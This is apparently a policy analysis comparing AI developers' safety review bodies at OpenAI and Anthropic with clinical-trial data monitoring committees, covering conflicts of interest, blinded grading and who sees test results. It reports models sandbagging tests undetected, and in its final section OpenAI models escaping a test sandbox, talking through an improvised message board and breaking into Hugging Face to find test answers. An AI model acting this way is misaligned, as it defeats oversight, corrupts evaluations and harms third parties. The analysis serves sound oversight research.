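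The two companies also differ in what outsiders can check. OpenAI doesn't publish the SAG's membership, so outsiders can't tell whether a member leads the team whose model is under review. Anthropic has publicly named Kaplan as RSO. Kaplan shares the RSO's decisions with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both are co-founders of the company.

According to Anthropic's share-offering filing of October 2026, trustees may not hold the company's stock directly, while the seven co-founders own stakes in it. *Fortune* reported from the filing that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, and that their joint company could keep its 50.1% of the vote if they did. A co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) therefore has a personal interest in the company's value and a share in controlling it.

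### What stock does to a decision

Suppose a reviewer at a developer owns $4 million of its stock and thinks a new model needs two more months of testing. The reviewer expects the delay to cut the company's value by 1%, which would take $40,000 off the value of that stock. A data monitoring committee member on a fixed fee of $10,000 a year receives the same amount whether the trial continues or stops.

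Stock also gives the reviewer a financial reason to avoid an accident. Suppose that releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the company worthless, and that the extra testing would remove this risk. The reviewer's expected loss from releasing now is 1% of $4 million in stock, or $40,000, which equals the cost of the delay. If the chance of disaster were 0.5%, the reviewer would expect to lose less money by releasing now than by delaying.

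This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If the disaster did $200 billion of damage, a 0.5% chance of it would cost the public $1 billion on average, compared with $20,000 for the reviewer. A stockholder can't lose more than the value of the stock, however large the harm to other people, so stock makes a reviewer careful about the company's survival but not careful enough about a catastrophe.

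A pledge to give most of the stock away weakens the incentive without removing it. If the reviewer had pledged 80%, the delay would cost the reviewer $8,000 and the chosen charities $32,000. Someone who cares a lot about those charities might count the whole $40,000 as a loss.

A conscientious reviewer might not change a safety judgment over $40,000, but the reviewer's colleagues also own stock and would lose money from a delay too. DMC members can also have financial interests that the example leaves out. A member whom the sponsor pays by the meeting loses later fees if the trial stops, and one who often serves on DMCs may hope that the sponsor will hire them again.

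### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The SSC's members don't work for OpenAI, but most of them help direct it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, counted ten directors on the nonprofit's board in September 2026, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

The exception was Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. It also requires at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, by late October 2026. OpenAI had not named one by September. If it chose an existing director and changed nothing else, eight of the ten directors would still sit on both boards.

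The overlap matters because a director who approved a business plan that depends on a new model might later have to decide, as a member of the SSC, whether to halt the model's release. The equivalent in a trial would be letting the sponsor's directors sit on the DMC as long as its chair came from outside the sponsor.

OpenAI addresses this conflict mainly through a legal duty. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. The same restriction applies to decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on where their duties lie, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer.

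FDA's rules are meant to keep people with a conflict of interest off the committee, while OpenAI's rule lets them serve but requires them to ignore the conflict. That duty is useful because it gives directors a legal reason to resist investors, and the attorney general can enforce it. But an outsider can check whether a reviewer owns stock much more easily than whether the reviewer ignored it when making a decision. The duty also doesn't address a director's sincere belief, which the company's managers may share, that humanity would benefit from getting the model soon.

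Not For Private Gain also argue that several directors have commercial reasons to care about OpenAI's success. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both companies are OpenAI customers large enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. By the campaign's count, six of the ten directors have ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Vélez and Vince, they are:

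- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has invested in companies that are OpenAI's partners and suppliers
- Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models
- Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs Poe, a major customer of OpenAI
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres

The criticism applies more strongly to the boards than to the SSC, because only D'Angelo, of the four members OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, is on the list. The campaign does not show that Vélez or Vince has joined the committee. A bank that buys OpenAI's models might want a better model quickly, but it also has an interest in security because a failure could hurt its own customers. FDA's rule against ongoing financial relationships would still keep the head of a large customer off a DMC, regardless of which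 interest was stronger.

OpenAI's agreement with California is less strict about financial ties. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides who qualifies. Sponsors also screen their own DMC members, but FDA gives them a specific rule on financial ties to apply.

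The nonprofit has a financial interest in the company. The campaign estimated that the nonprofit's shares were worth about $190 billion, based on OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 1%, those shares would be worth about $1.9 billion less on paper. SSC members have no personal claim to the nonprofit's money, but their decision would leave their own organisation with less for its charitable work.

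The SSC has nonetheless used its power. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that the company had not objected. This is good evidence that overlapping boards have not made the SSC a formality. But little is public about why it asked for the delays or how much they hurt the company, so the testimony doesn't show how the members would act if a delay threatened the company's position.

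### Anthropic's trustees

The LTBT's trustees come closest to FDA's standard on employment and money. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, but trustees now choose their own successors, so management can't replace one by waiting for a term to end and appointing someone else.

The weak point in the trustees' independence is that they may later work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 and became an Anthropic executive. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of the job affected his conduct as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to join the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, as a DMC chair who hopes for consulting work might. A waiting period between the two jobs would remove at least part of that incentive, which a ban on holding stock leaves in place.

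The trustees and the outside directors on OpenAI's SSC are also far removed from decisions about particular models. At both companies, the people with the fewest ties to the company tend to be the least involved with the test results, whereas a DMC's outside members interpret the detailed results themselves.

### Whether only insiders know enough

The argument for leaving safety review to employees is that outsiders, however independent, know too little to do it well. A developer's staff know how they trained the model, how earlier versions behaved and which tests tend to give misleading scores. An outsider who reads a report shortly before release could miss a danger that one of the developer's engineers would recognise.

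Drug companies raise a similar objection to strict rules for DMCs. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) describes their comments on FDA's draft. The trade group PhRMA asked for more flexibility on conflicts of interest because DMCs have multiplied and few people are qualified to serve on them. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug company, said that experts without strong views may be hard to find in fields such as rare diseases. It suggested that disclosing conflicts could matter as much as avoiding them.

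FDA warns that too narrow a definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with sponsors in the past. Its rule on financial ties therefore covers ongoing relationships but can permit earlier ones. FDA also wants sponsors to consider what training new committee members need before their first meeting. The sponsor's employees can still share what they know in the committee's open session.

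Sponsors pay DMC members and have few qualified people to choose from, but they still find outsiders to serve. This weakens the claim that reviewers must be employees to have the necessary expertise. Kolter, an academic expert in machine learning, is also a qualified outsider. A company engineer can tell a committee why a test score is misleading without having a vote on whether to release the model.

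The comparison has limits. Many heart specialists have treated heart attacks for decades without working for the company whose drug is on trial, and they can apply that experience directly to a table of heart attacks. But much of the knowledge needed to interpret a test of an unreleased model is about that model, and only its developer has it. Anthropic's trustees show how hard it is to get every quality in one group. Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs are distinguished in economics and astrophysics, but neither field prepares a person to judge a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

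Outside experts on AI may have conflicts of interest because some have worked for, advised or invested in another developer. FDA's draft rule on direct competitors would exclude those with a continuing tie. A developer could instead let them serve and disclose their ties, as Samsung Bioepis suggested. That would require the developer to publish the reviewers' names and financial interests.

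## Whether those who run the tests also judge them

Even reviewers with no stake in a company depend on other people for their evidence. By the time a committee reads a table of results, someone has chosen what to measure, someone has measured it and someone has settled the unclear cases. That makes four jobs in all:

- Designing the test: choosing what to measure and what result would count as a warning
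- Running it: carrying out the test and recording what happened
- Classifying ambiguous outcomes: deciding, for instance, whether chest pain was a heart attack or whether a model's half-correct answer was useful
- Deciding what the whole shows: weighing all the results and drawing a conclusion

If someone who does all four expects a model to be harmless but it gets a high score, they can decide that the test was too easy, mark the doubtful answers as failures, or give that test less weight than the others. Any of these might be correct, but an outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the tester made the change because it was justified or because it gave the expected result.

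### The independent statistical group

In clinical trials, different people run the tests and judge the results. The sponsor and its advisers design the test and write it into the protocol before any results exist. Investigators at the hospitals run it, and the independent statistical group turns their records into the closed report that the data monitoring committee (DMC) reads.

Typically, the sponsor's statisticians write the programs that produce the tables and test them on invented treatment assignments. A separate party holds the list of real assignments and gives it only to the independent group. That group runs the programs with the real list and checks the output before presenting it to the DMC.

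The sponsor's own statistician could do the calculations just as well, but could then no longer give the sponsor unbiased advice on changes to the trial. The FDA therefore preferred an outside statistician in its 2006 guidance, especially for trials meant to give definitive evidence that a treatment works. Whoever does the calculations should also have little contact with the people managing the trial.

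The group still works from the sponsor's database. If a hospital never recorded a heart attack, or recorded it as indigestion, the closed report will contain the same mistake.

### Blinded adjudication

Endpoint adjudication is meant to catch such mistakes. A hospital that suspects a heart attack sends in the patient's notes, heart tracings and blood tests, and staff remove anything that would reveal the treatment. Usually two specialists then classify the event separately, using a written definition, and a third person or a discussion settles any disagreement.

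A few doubtful cases can change a DMC's decision. In the hypothetical diabetes trial, there were 28 heart attacks in the drug group and 12 in the comparison group. Suppose the specialists had known who was taking the drug and had rejected six of the drug group's cases as unproven. The count would have been 22 against 12. Chance alone would produce a split at least that bad for the drug about once in 16 trials, instead of less than once in a hundred, and the DMC might well have taken no further action.

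### How much blinding changes results

Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which two assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, one who knew which treatment the patient had received and one who did not. Their main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient could function.

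Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received produced odds ratios that were on average 36% lower than those from assessors who didn't know (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated arm divided by the odds in the other arm. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

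If 50 of 100 untreated patients do badly and a blinded assessor counts 44 of 100 treated patients as doing badly, an assessor who knows who was treated and has the average bias would count about 33. The two kinds of assessor agreed about most patients, and the bias came from a small number of misclassified patients. The trials varied widely, and in some of them the unblinded assessors judged the treatment less favorably than the blinded ones did.

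*Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates* (Ndounga Diakou et al., 2016), a later Cochrane review by some of the same researchers, seems at first to contradict this. It pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients and compared treatment effects based on outcomes judged by hospital doctors with those based on outcomes judged by a central adjudication committee. On average there was no difference (ratio of odds ratios 1.00, confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

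Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the effect of an assessor knowing the treatment, while the Cochrane review measured the effect of adding a committee. In 35 of the Cochrane review's 47 trials, the hospital doctors were already blinded, so the committee had no bias from knowing the treatment to correct.

In the other 12 trials the hospital doctors knew the treatment, and the results depended on how cases reached the committee:

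- In two trials the committee's cases came to it independently of those doctors. The ratio was 0.76, meaning that the doctors saw a larger benefit than the committee did, as in the 2012 review.
- In ten trials the committee only rechecked events that the doctors had already identified. The ratio was 1.11, so there was no sign that the doctors had exaggerated the benefit.

Neither figure clearly differs from 1, and there are only two trials. But the pattern makes sense, because a committee can't reclassify a heart attack that nobody sent to it.

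This problem came up in RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in which patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. An FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, reviewed case files in 2010 and reported that the trial had mishandled possible heart problems, more often in the drug's favour than against it. Researchers at Duke University later reclassified the events and got much the same overall result. His suspicion was reasonable, but it took years to resolve because the people who first handled the cases knew the treatment.

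Together, the reviews suggest that a developer would gain more by hiding information from the first person who scores a result than by adding a second panel later. The 36% figure doesn't carry over to AI because it comes from comparisons between two trial arms, where an assessor who is equally lenient towards everyone distorts the result less. A developer often compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, and general leniency shifts that score directly.

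### How OpenAI produces a Capabilities Report

OpenAI's staff design and run most of its tests. For biological weapons, they use questions from specialists that cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, are meant to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model.

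Running a test involves a lot of judgment. A tester who gives the model poor instructions or too few attempts can make a dangerous model look safe without altering any scores.

OpenAI's framework does not require the people who run the tests to be different from those who write the Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In a trial, the independent statistical group would keep those jobs separate. The framework also has no separate panel for unclear results, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes outside groups that began assessing some of the company's work in November 2026.

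OpenAI's head of safety also has some authority over both the testing and the judging. The leaders of the company's research on cyber, biological and self-improvement capabilities all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to OpenAI's reply to a report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. The head of safety shares oversight of the framework with the SAG.

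The SAG then decides what the results show. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the current framework, OpenAI reported that the SAG had reviewed the evaluations and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category.

### Where a threshold limits judgment

OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before it sees the scores. This limits the SAG's discretion in one way, since the SAG can't dismiss a score above a threshold without looking for more evidence.

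The SAG has discretion in how it weighs that evidence. The finding must reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were. A reviewer can therefore discount a high score because the test was poor, or distrust a low one for the same reason. Outsiders can't check how often either happens, because the framework does not give the indicative thresholds as numbers.

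Developers have good reasons not to decide by test scores alone. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. For example, a model that answers written questions about laboratory work might still be little help to a novice doing that work. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, so judgment made the rule stricter in those cases.

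GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest public example. In early August the company said that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two thresholds, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the testers did next:

1. They ran the model on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. It scored 100%.
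2. They worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training. So they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.
3. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
4. Experts then set it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

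OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence is strong partly because little of it needed interpretation, since an attack either runs a command on the target computer or doesn't.

The second step is more awkward because the testers replaced a test after seeing its result, which FDA would not want a sponsor to do with an endpoint. They had a good reason, and the new test confirmed the old one. But a team that wanted a lower score could raise the same concern about contamination and keep building tests until it got one. A developer could guard against this by writing down in advance what would justify replacing a test, or by leaving the choice to someone who has not seen the score. OpenAI's account doesn't mention the SAG, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the testing team reviewed the decision.

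Ordinary error is another problem. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. An independent statistical group that repeats the analysis separately might find such a mistake earlier.

A model may deliberately do badly on a test, a problem with no real equivalent in a clinical trial. When testers pushed Astra to do this, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI has mostly seen this when the model was instructed to do it, and found Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall. But anyone interpreting a low score on a dangerous-capability test has to consider that the model may have underperformed on purpose. The Preparedness Framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this problem or, if there is none, a cautious upper estimate of what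 the model could have scored, which again requires judgment.

### How Anthropic reviews its own assessments

Anthropic subjects the draft Risk Report to internal criticism before it reaches the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a stage that OpenAI's published rules lack. Anthropic also commits in its policy to putting significant effort into investigating the case that a model is dangerous. A drafting team might otherwise collect mainly reassuring evidence.

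Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does some of the checking. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, introduced the team in January 2024 and described its purpose as finding ways the company's alignment methods and evaluations could fail. In 2025 Anthropic published the team's written review alongside a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Publication and the rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal comments both make it harder for executives to ignore an objection quietly.

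These reviewers still see the argument only after colleagues have drafted it, much as some adjudication committees see only the events that hospital doctors selected. They can easily criticise a weak test that the draft describes, but they may overlook a test that nobody ran.

Anthropic designed and ran its own tests, and it also judged how much their faults mattered. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The testers had recorded these omissions in their internal report. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought stronger, although one reading of the policy would have required an amendment first. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right.

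Anthropic has come to rely less on fixed thresholds. Williams and Freund describe the first version of the policy as giving each capability level its own required protections. The current version still has thresholds, but some are hard to test. The one for automated research is met if AI has doubled the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace, and a single score can't show whether that has happened. In April 2026 Anthropic had to explain that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

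Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that ruling out that a model had reached a research threshold had become uncomfortably subjective. It supplemented that judgment by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Critics can examine the report's argument, but Anthropic's own staff wrote it.

AI may soon do much of the testing and analysis. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems produce much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts across the industry consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. The separation between testing and judging would then have to apply to models as well as people.

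| Job | Clinical trial | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Sponsor and its advisers, in a protocol | Staff; the SAG approves the threat models behind the tests | Staff specialists |
| Running it | Investigators; the independent statistical group prepares results by arm | Staff, with outside testers for some work | Staff, with outside testers for some work |
| Classifying ambiguous outcomes | Often a committee that does not know the treatment | No separate body in the framework | No separate body in the policy |
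| Deciding what the whole shows | DMC, which advises the sponsor | SAG, which advises the chief executive | Chief executive and RSO, after internal criticism |

### Scoring transcripts without knowing the model

The third row describes the trial practice that a developer could most easily copy. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model gives novices more useful help with dangerous laboratory work than the model it already sells. It has 120 questions and has decided in advance to treat useful answers to 72 of them (60%) as a warning.

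A coordinator who doesn't work on either model collects 120 answers from each. The coordinator removes names, dates and technical settings, gives each answer a random number and shuffles all 240. Two biologists independently score every answer as useful or not, using a written definition, and a third settles disagreements. Nobody learns which model wrote which answer until the scores are final.

Suppose 100 of the new model's 120 answers are clear-cut, 62 of them useful, and the other 20 are borderline. Graders who know that a high score would delay the release count four of the borderline answers as useful, bringing the total to 66 (55%). Graders who don't know which model they are grading count 11, bringing the total to 73 (61%). The two groups could agree on 113 of the 120 answers and still put the model on opposite sides of the threshold. Graders can also make the opposite error. One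 who has spent years worrying about biological weapons may find danger in a vague answer from any new model.

This procedure would keep the graders from knowing which model wrote an answer, and so what score the company hopes for. The coordinator could also withhold the running total and the 60% threshold, so the graders wouldn't know when a single answer could decide the result. To check whether the graders were too strict or too lenient overall, the coordinator could mix in some answers whose quality had already been agreed on by experts.

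Blinding graders would not completely hide which model wrote an answer, because models have habits of phrasing and layout that a regular user recognises. Rewriting the answers to remove those habits might also remove detail that makes them useful. The coordinator could check the blinding by asking graders to guess the model each time. But if the new model is much better, graders may guess correctly just by assuming it wrote the best answers, so a high rate of correct guesses wouldn't prove that the blinding had failed.

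Using an AI model as the grader doesn't solve this. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that some language models could recognize their own writing and tended to score it higher than people did. Removing the model's name from a transcript would not prevent this bias.

Blinding would also do little for tests like ExploitBench, where a computer can check whether the attack worked. Nor would it fix a transcript that is misleading because the tester gave the model poor instructions or the model held back. The coordinator would also need a complete list of the runs, including failed and abandoned ones. Otherwise, testers could choose which transcripts to send, and the graders would be like an adjudication committee that sees only the heart attacks someone decided to report.

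## Who sees the results and who is kept from seeing them

In a clinical trial, the data monitoring committee (DMC) sees the results for each treatment group, but the sponsor's decision-makers do not. For them to remain unaware safely, someone else must be tracking harms such as a growing number of heart attacks. The DMC can do this without disturbing the trial only if it keeps the results confidential.

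AI developers have adopted part of this arrangement. Their review bodies receive test results, in varying detail, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule keeping results from executives until the reviewers have reached a judgment. At both companies, staff and management normally see the results first, and the most independent outsiders see them last.

### What a DMC can ask to see

FDA's 2024 draft guidance puts more weight than before on giving the DMC results on benefit as well as harm, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). In the hypothetical diabetes trial, for example, the DMC has seen 28 heart attacks on the drug and 12 on placebo. If the drug is also meant to prevent kidney failure, there might be 15 cases on the drug and 60 on placebo. A committee that saw only the safety tables might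 then stop the trial and deprive patients of a drug that had prevented 45 cases of kidney failure. If the kidney failure counts were instead 38 on the drug and 37 on placebo, there would be no benefit to offset the 16 extra heart attacks, and the committee would have good reason to stop.

The FDA expects a DMC to recommend stopping a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop for benefit. The committee can't apply that rule sensibly without both sets of figures.

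The sponsor should identify in advance the adverse events that worry it most, so that the DMC can compare their rates between groups. The committee may choose to review every serious adverse event or only certain kinds. The draft also says that if FDA knows of a danger from another of the sponsor's trials, the agency may ask the sponsor to confirm that the DMC knows about it, or to arrange for FDA to speak to the committee directly.

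Only the DMC and its statisticians see the comparison between groups, so the sponsor may learn of a safety problem late. As King & Spalding notes, FDA accepts that a DMC may need stronger evidence to raise a safety concern with the sponsor than the sponsor would need to report a serious risk to FDA. A committee that sees 18 heart attacks in one group and 12 in the other may therefore wait for more data before raising a concern, while the sponsor remains unaware of the difference. The people who run trials accept this delay because a premature warning can also do harm.

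### The Contrave leak

Contrave is a weight-loss pill that combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. It can raise blood pressure and pulse, so in 2011 the FDA declined to approve it until its maker, Orexigen Therapeutics, had tested its effect on the heart. The company began LIGHT, a trial that enrolled 8,910 overweight or obese people at increased risk of heart disease.

FDA would consider approving the drug after about a quarter of the planned 378 events (heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease) had occurred, if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk of such events. The trial would then continue until the results could rule out a 40% increase. A small group at Orexigen had to see the early results to apply for approval, but everyone else involved in the trial was supposed to remain unaware of them.

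The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014. It had already learned that Orexigen had shared the early results too widely, and it required the company to run a new heart trial. On March 3, 2015, the early results became public in a patent claiming the drug's use to reduce cardiovascular risk and in a securities filing by Orexigen. The company's share price rose sharply.

Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic, who led the trial, published the figures with colleagues in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2016). The hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two groups, and a ratio below 1 favours Contrave. The middle row of the table is the last row minus the first.

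| Stage | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90) |
| Between 25% and 50% | 43 | 55 | |
| First 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (99.7% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.34) |

Someone who read the patent would have concluded that Contrave reduced the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 41%, based on 35 events in the Contrave group and 59 in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable in fewer than one in a hundred trials. But in the next batch of events, Contrave did worse than placebo, and most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

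The trial's academic leaders recommended stopping it, and they and the companies announced its end in May 2015. The final hazard ratio was 0.95, but the trial had too few events to rule out a 40% increase in risk, and Nissen and colleagues concluded that the drug's cardiovascular safety was still uncertain. The new trial that the FDA had required also stopped early.

The leak damaged the trial's ability to continue because Contrave was already in pharmacies, so participants who heard that it protected the heart could leave the trial and ask their doctors for it. It also gave doctors and patients an encouraging figure, 0.59, that the trial's own results soon undermined when the estimate rose to 0.88. The leak probably didn't cause that change, because estimates based on a few dozen events often move that much. The DMC would have known to treat 0.59 with caution, but investors and patients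 had no committee to explain this to them.

One trial can't show how often leaks do this much harm, and few trials involve a drug that is already on sale. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to share results with only a few people. Orexigen had a legitimate reason to do so, but the results spread further. An AI developer has many more such reasons, because it has to secure a dangerous model as soon as it knows the model is dangerous.

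### From transcripts to summaries

The hypothetical biology test from the discussion of blinded grading had 120 questions, and 72 useful answers counted as a warning. Graders who didn't know which model they were grading found 73. A reviewer could receive that evidence in any of four forms, from the most detailed to the least:

1. **Raw transcripts.** The reviewer gets all 120 answers, with the instructions the testers gave the model and any reasoning it wrote down.
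2. **Scores.** The reviewer learns that 73 answers out of 120, or 61%, were useful.
3. **A written report.** The testers give the score and explain what they think it means. They may mention that 20 of the answers were borderline.
4. **A summary.** The reviewer reads that the model slightly exceeded its warning level and that the planned safeguards are adequate.

If the graders had rejected two more borderline answers, the model would have fallen below the warning level. Someone with the transcripts can examine those answers and disagree with the graders, and a reader of a good report at least knows that the borderline answers exist. Someone who sees only the summary can't tell whether the result was close and has to trust whoever wrote it.

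No committee can read everything. OpenAI's reviews after the Hugging Face incident, described below, covered millions of records of model activity. A DMC works mostly from tables and doesn't read every patient's file either. But a committee needs to be able to check the records behind a report when it has doubts. Even a small random sample helps. If testers had scored 10% of a large set of answers wrongly, a reviewer who drew 30 at random would have a 96% chance of drawing at least one of the mistakes, but would still have to recognise it.

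### What reaches each body

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works mainly from the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, but it is also responsible for reviewing "all other relevant materials". It can request further tests, so it can probably get scores and transcripts on request. OpenAI keeps a record of the reports to the SAG and the group's decisions and reasons.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board has less direct access to the evidence than a data monitoring committee, which gets its reports from independent statisticians. It can demand reports, but they come from management, whose decisions it oversees.

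The SSC has used its right to ask for more data. In May 2026 court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter said the committee often did so before its final review, and that this delayed the model on many occasions. This is good evidence that the members don't simply accept what management first sends them, but it doesn't show whether the extra data consisted of transcripts, scores or another report.

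OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General also lets the SSC's chair, Kolter, observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security. This gives him the same access as the SSC members who sit on both boards. But the company's board also depends on management for information, so he will miss whatever management leaves out.

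The other route could give the committee much more direct access to the raw evidence. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the SSC could use this right to have its own engineers repeat a test or read a sample of transcripts. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and without staff they would have little time to examine what they are entitled to request.

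At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has the most direct access to the evidence. As an executive, the officer can presumably ask the testers for the results behind a draft Risk Report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) relies on briefings and the report itself, but the report comes with internal comments that show the trustees where Anthropic's staff disagreed with the draft.

| Who | What they normally receive | What else they can get | Who supplies it |
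|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | Results by treatment group | Further analyses, details of individual cases | Independent statistical group |
| RSO | Draft Risk Report with internal comments | Not specified, but probably most test results | Anthropic's staff |
| SAG | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Further tests, outside expert opinion | OpenAI's staff |
| LTBT | Briefings, the Risk Report and internal comments | An outside review of a Risk Report | Anthropic's management |
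| SSC | Briefings on evaluations of major models | Reports and information on demand | OpenAI's management |
| OpenAI's employees | What the company publishes | A summary of test results and SAG recommendations | OpenAI |

The last row has no counterpart in a trial, where a sponsor would never offer its staff the interim results. An OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendations, although the company can withhold highly sensitive information. This has some value at a developer, because an engineer who ran a test could notice and report errors in the summary's description of it. However, only employees who ask receive the summary, and it is the least detailed kind of evidence.

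Outside investigators have sometimes seen more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

FDA's argument for showing a DMC both benefit and harm applies only partly to these bodies. OpenAI's two reports to the SAG don't have to describe a model's potential benefits. Anthropic's Risk Reports do weigh benefits against risks, which is closer to what FDA wants. In a trial, however, the benefit and harm figures come from the same randomised comparison, whereas a developer's estimate of a model's benefits comes largely from people who hope to sell it and could be biased by that interest.

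### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of cyberattack skills got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI has published a detailed account of who noticed what.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it on August 26:

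- **Late May:** An internal team saw a model using a message board that the models had improvised inside an OpenAI system. The team also saw models reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cyberattack test in which models were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5:** Staff opened a security incident after the models' activity had put an internal service out of action. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the models meant.
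- **July 7:** Cyberattack tests resumed after some repairs.
- **July 11 to 13:** The models broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16 and 17:** Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- **July 19 to 21:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its models to the break-in on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

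Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the investigation that uncovered the models' role. On-call staff knew about the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for the response still did not know eight days later. This shorter gap is the most telling, because both groups worked for the same company on the same kind of problem and no confidentiality rule kept them from sharing information. OpenAI accepted that it should have responded earlier to some of the signs, a point that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasised.

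Part of the explanation may be how OpenAI classified the problem. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". A security engineer who sees an outage will want to repair the service and fix the vulnerability, while a safety researcher who hears that models with separate tasks are leaving each other messages might ask what else the models are doing. The SAG's published rules concern reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and an outage would not obviously belong in either kind of report.

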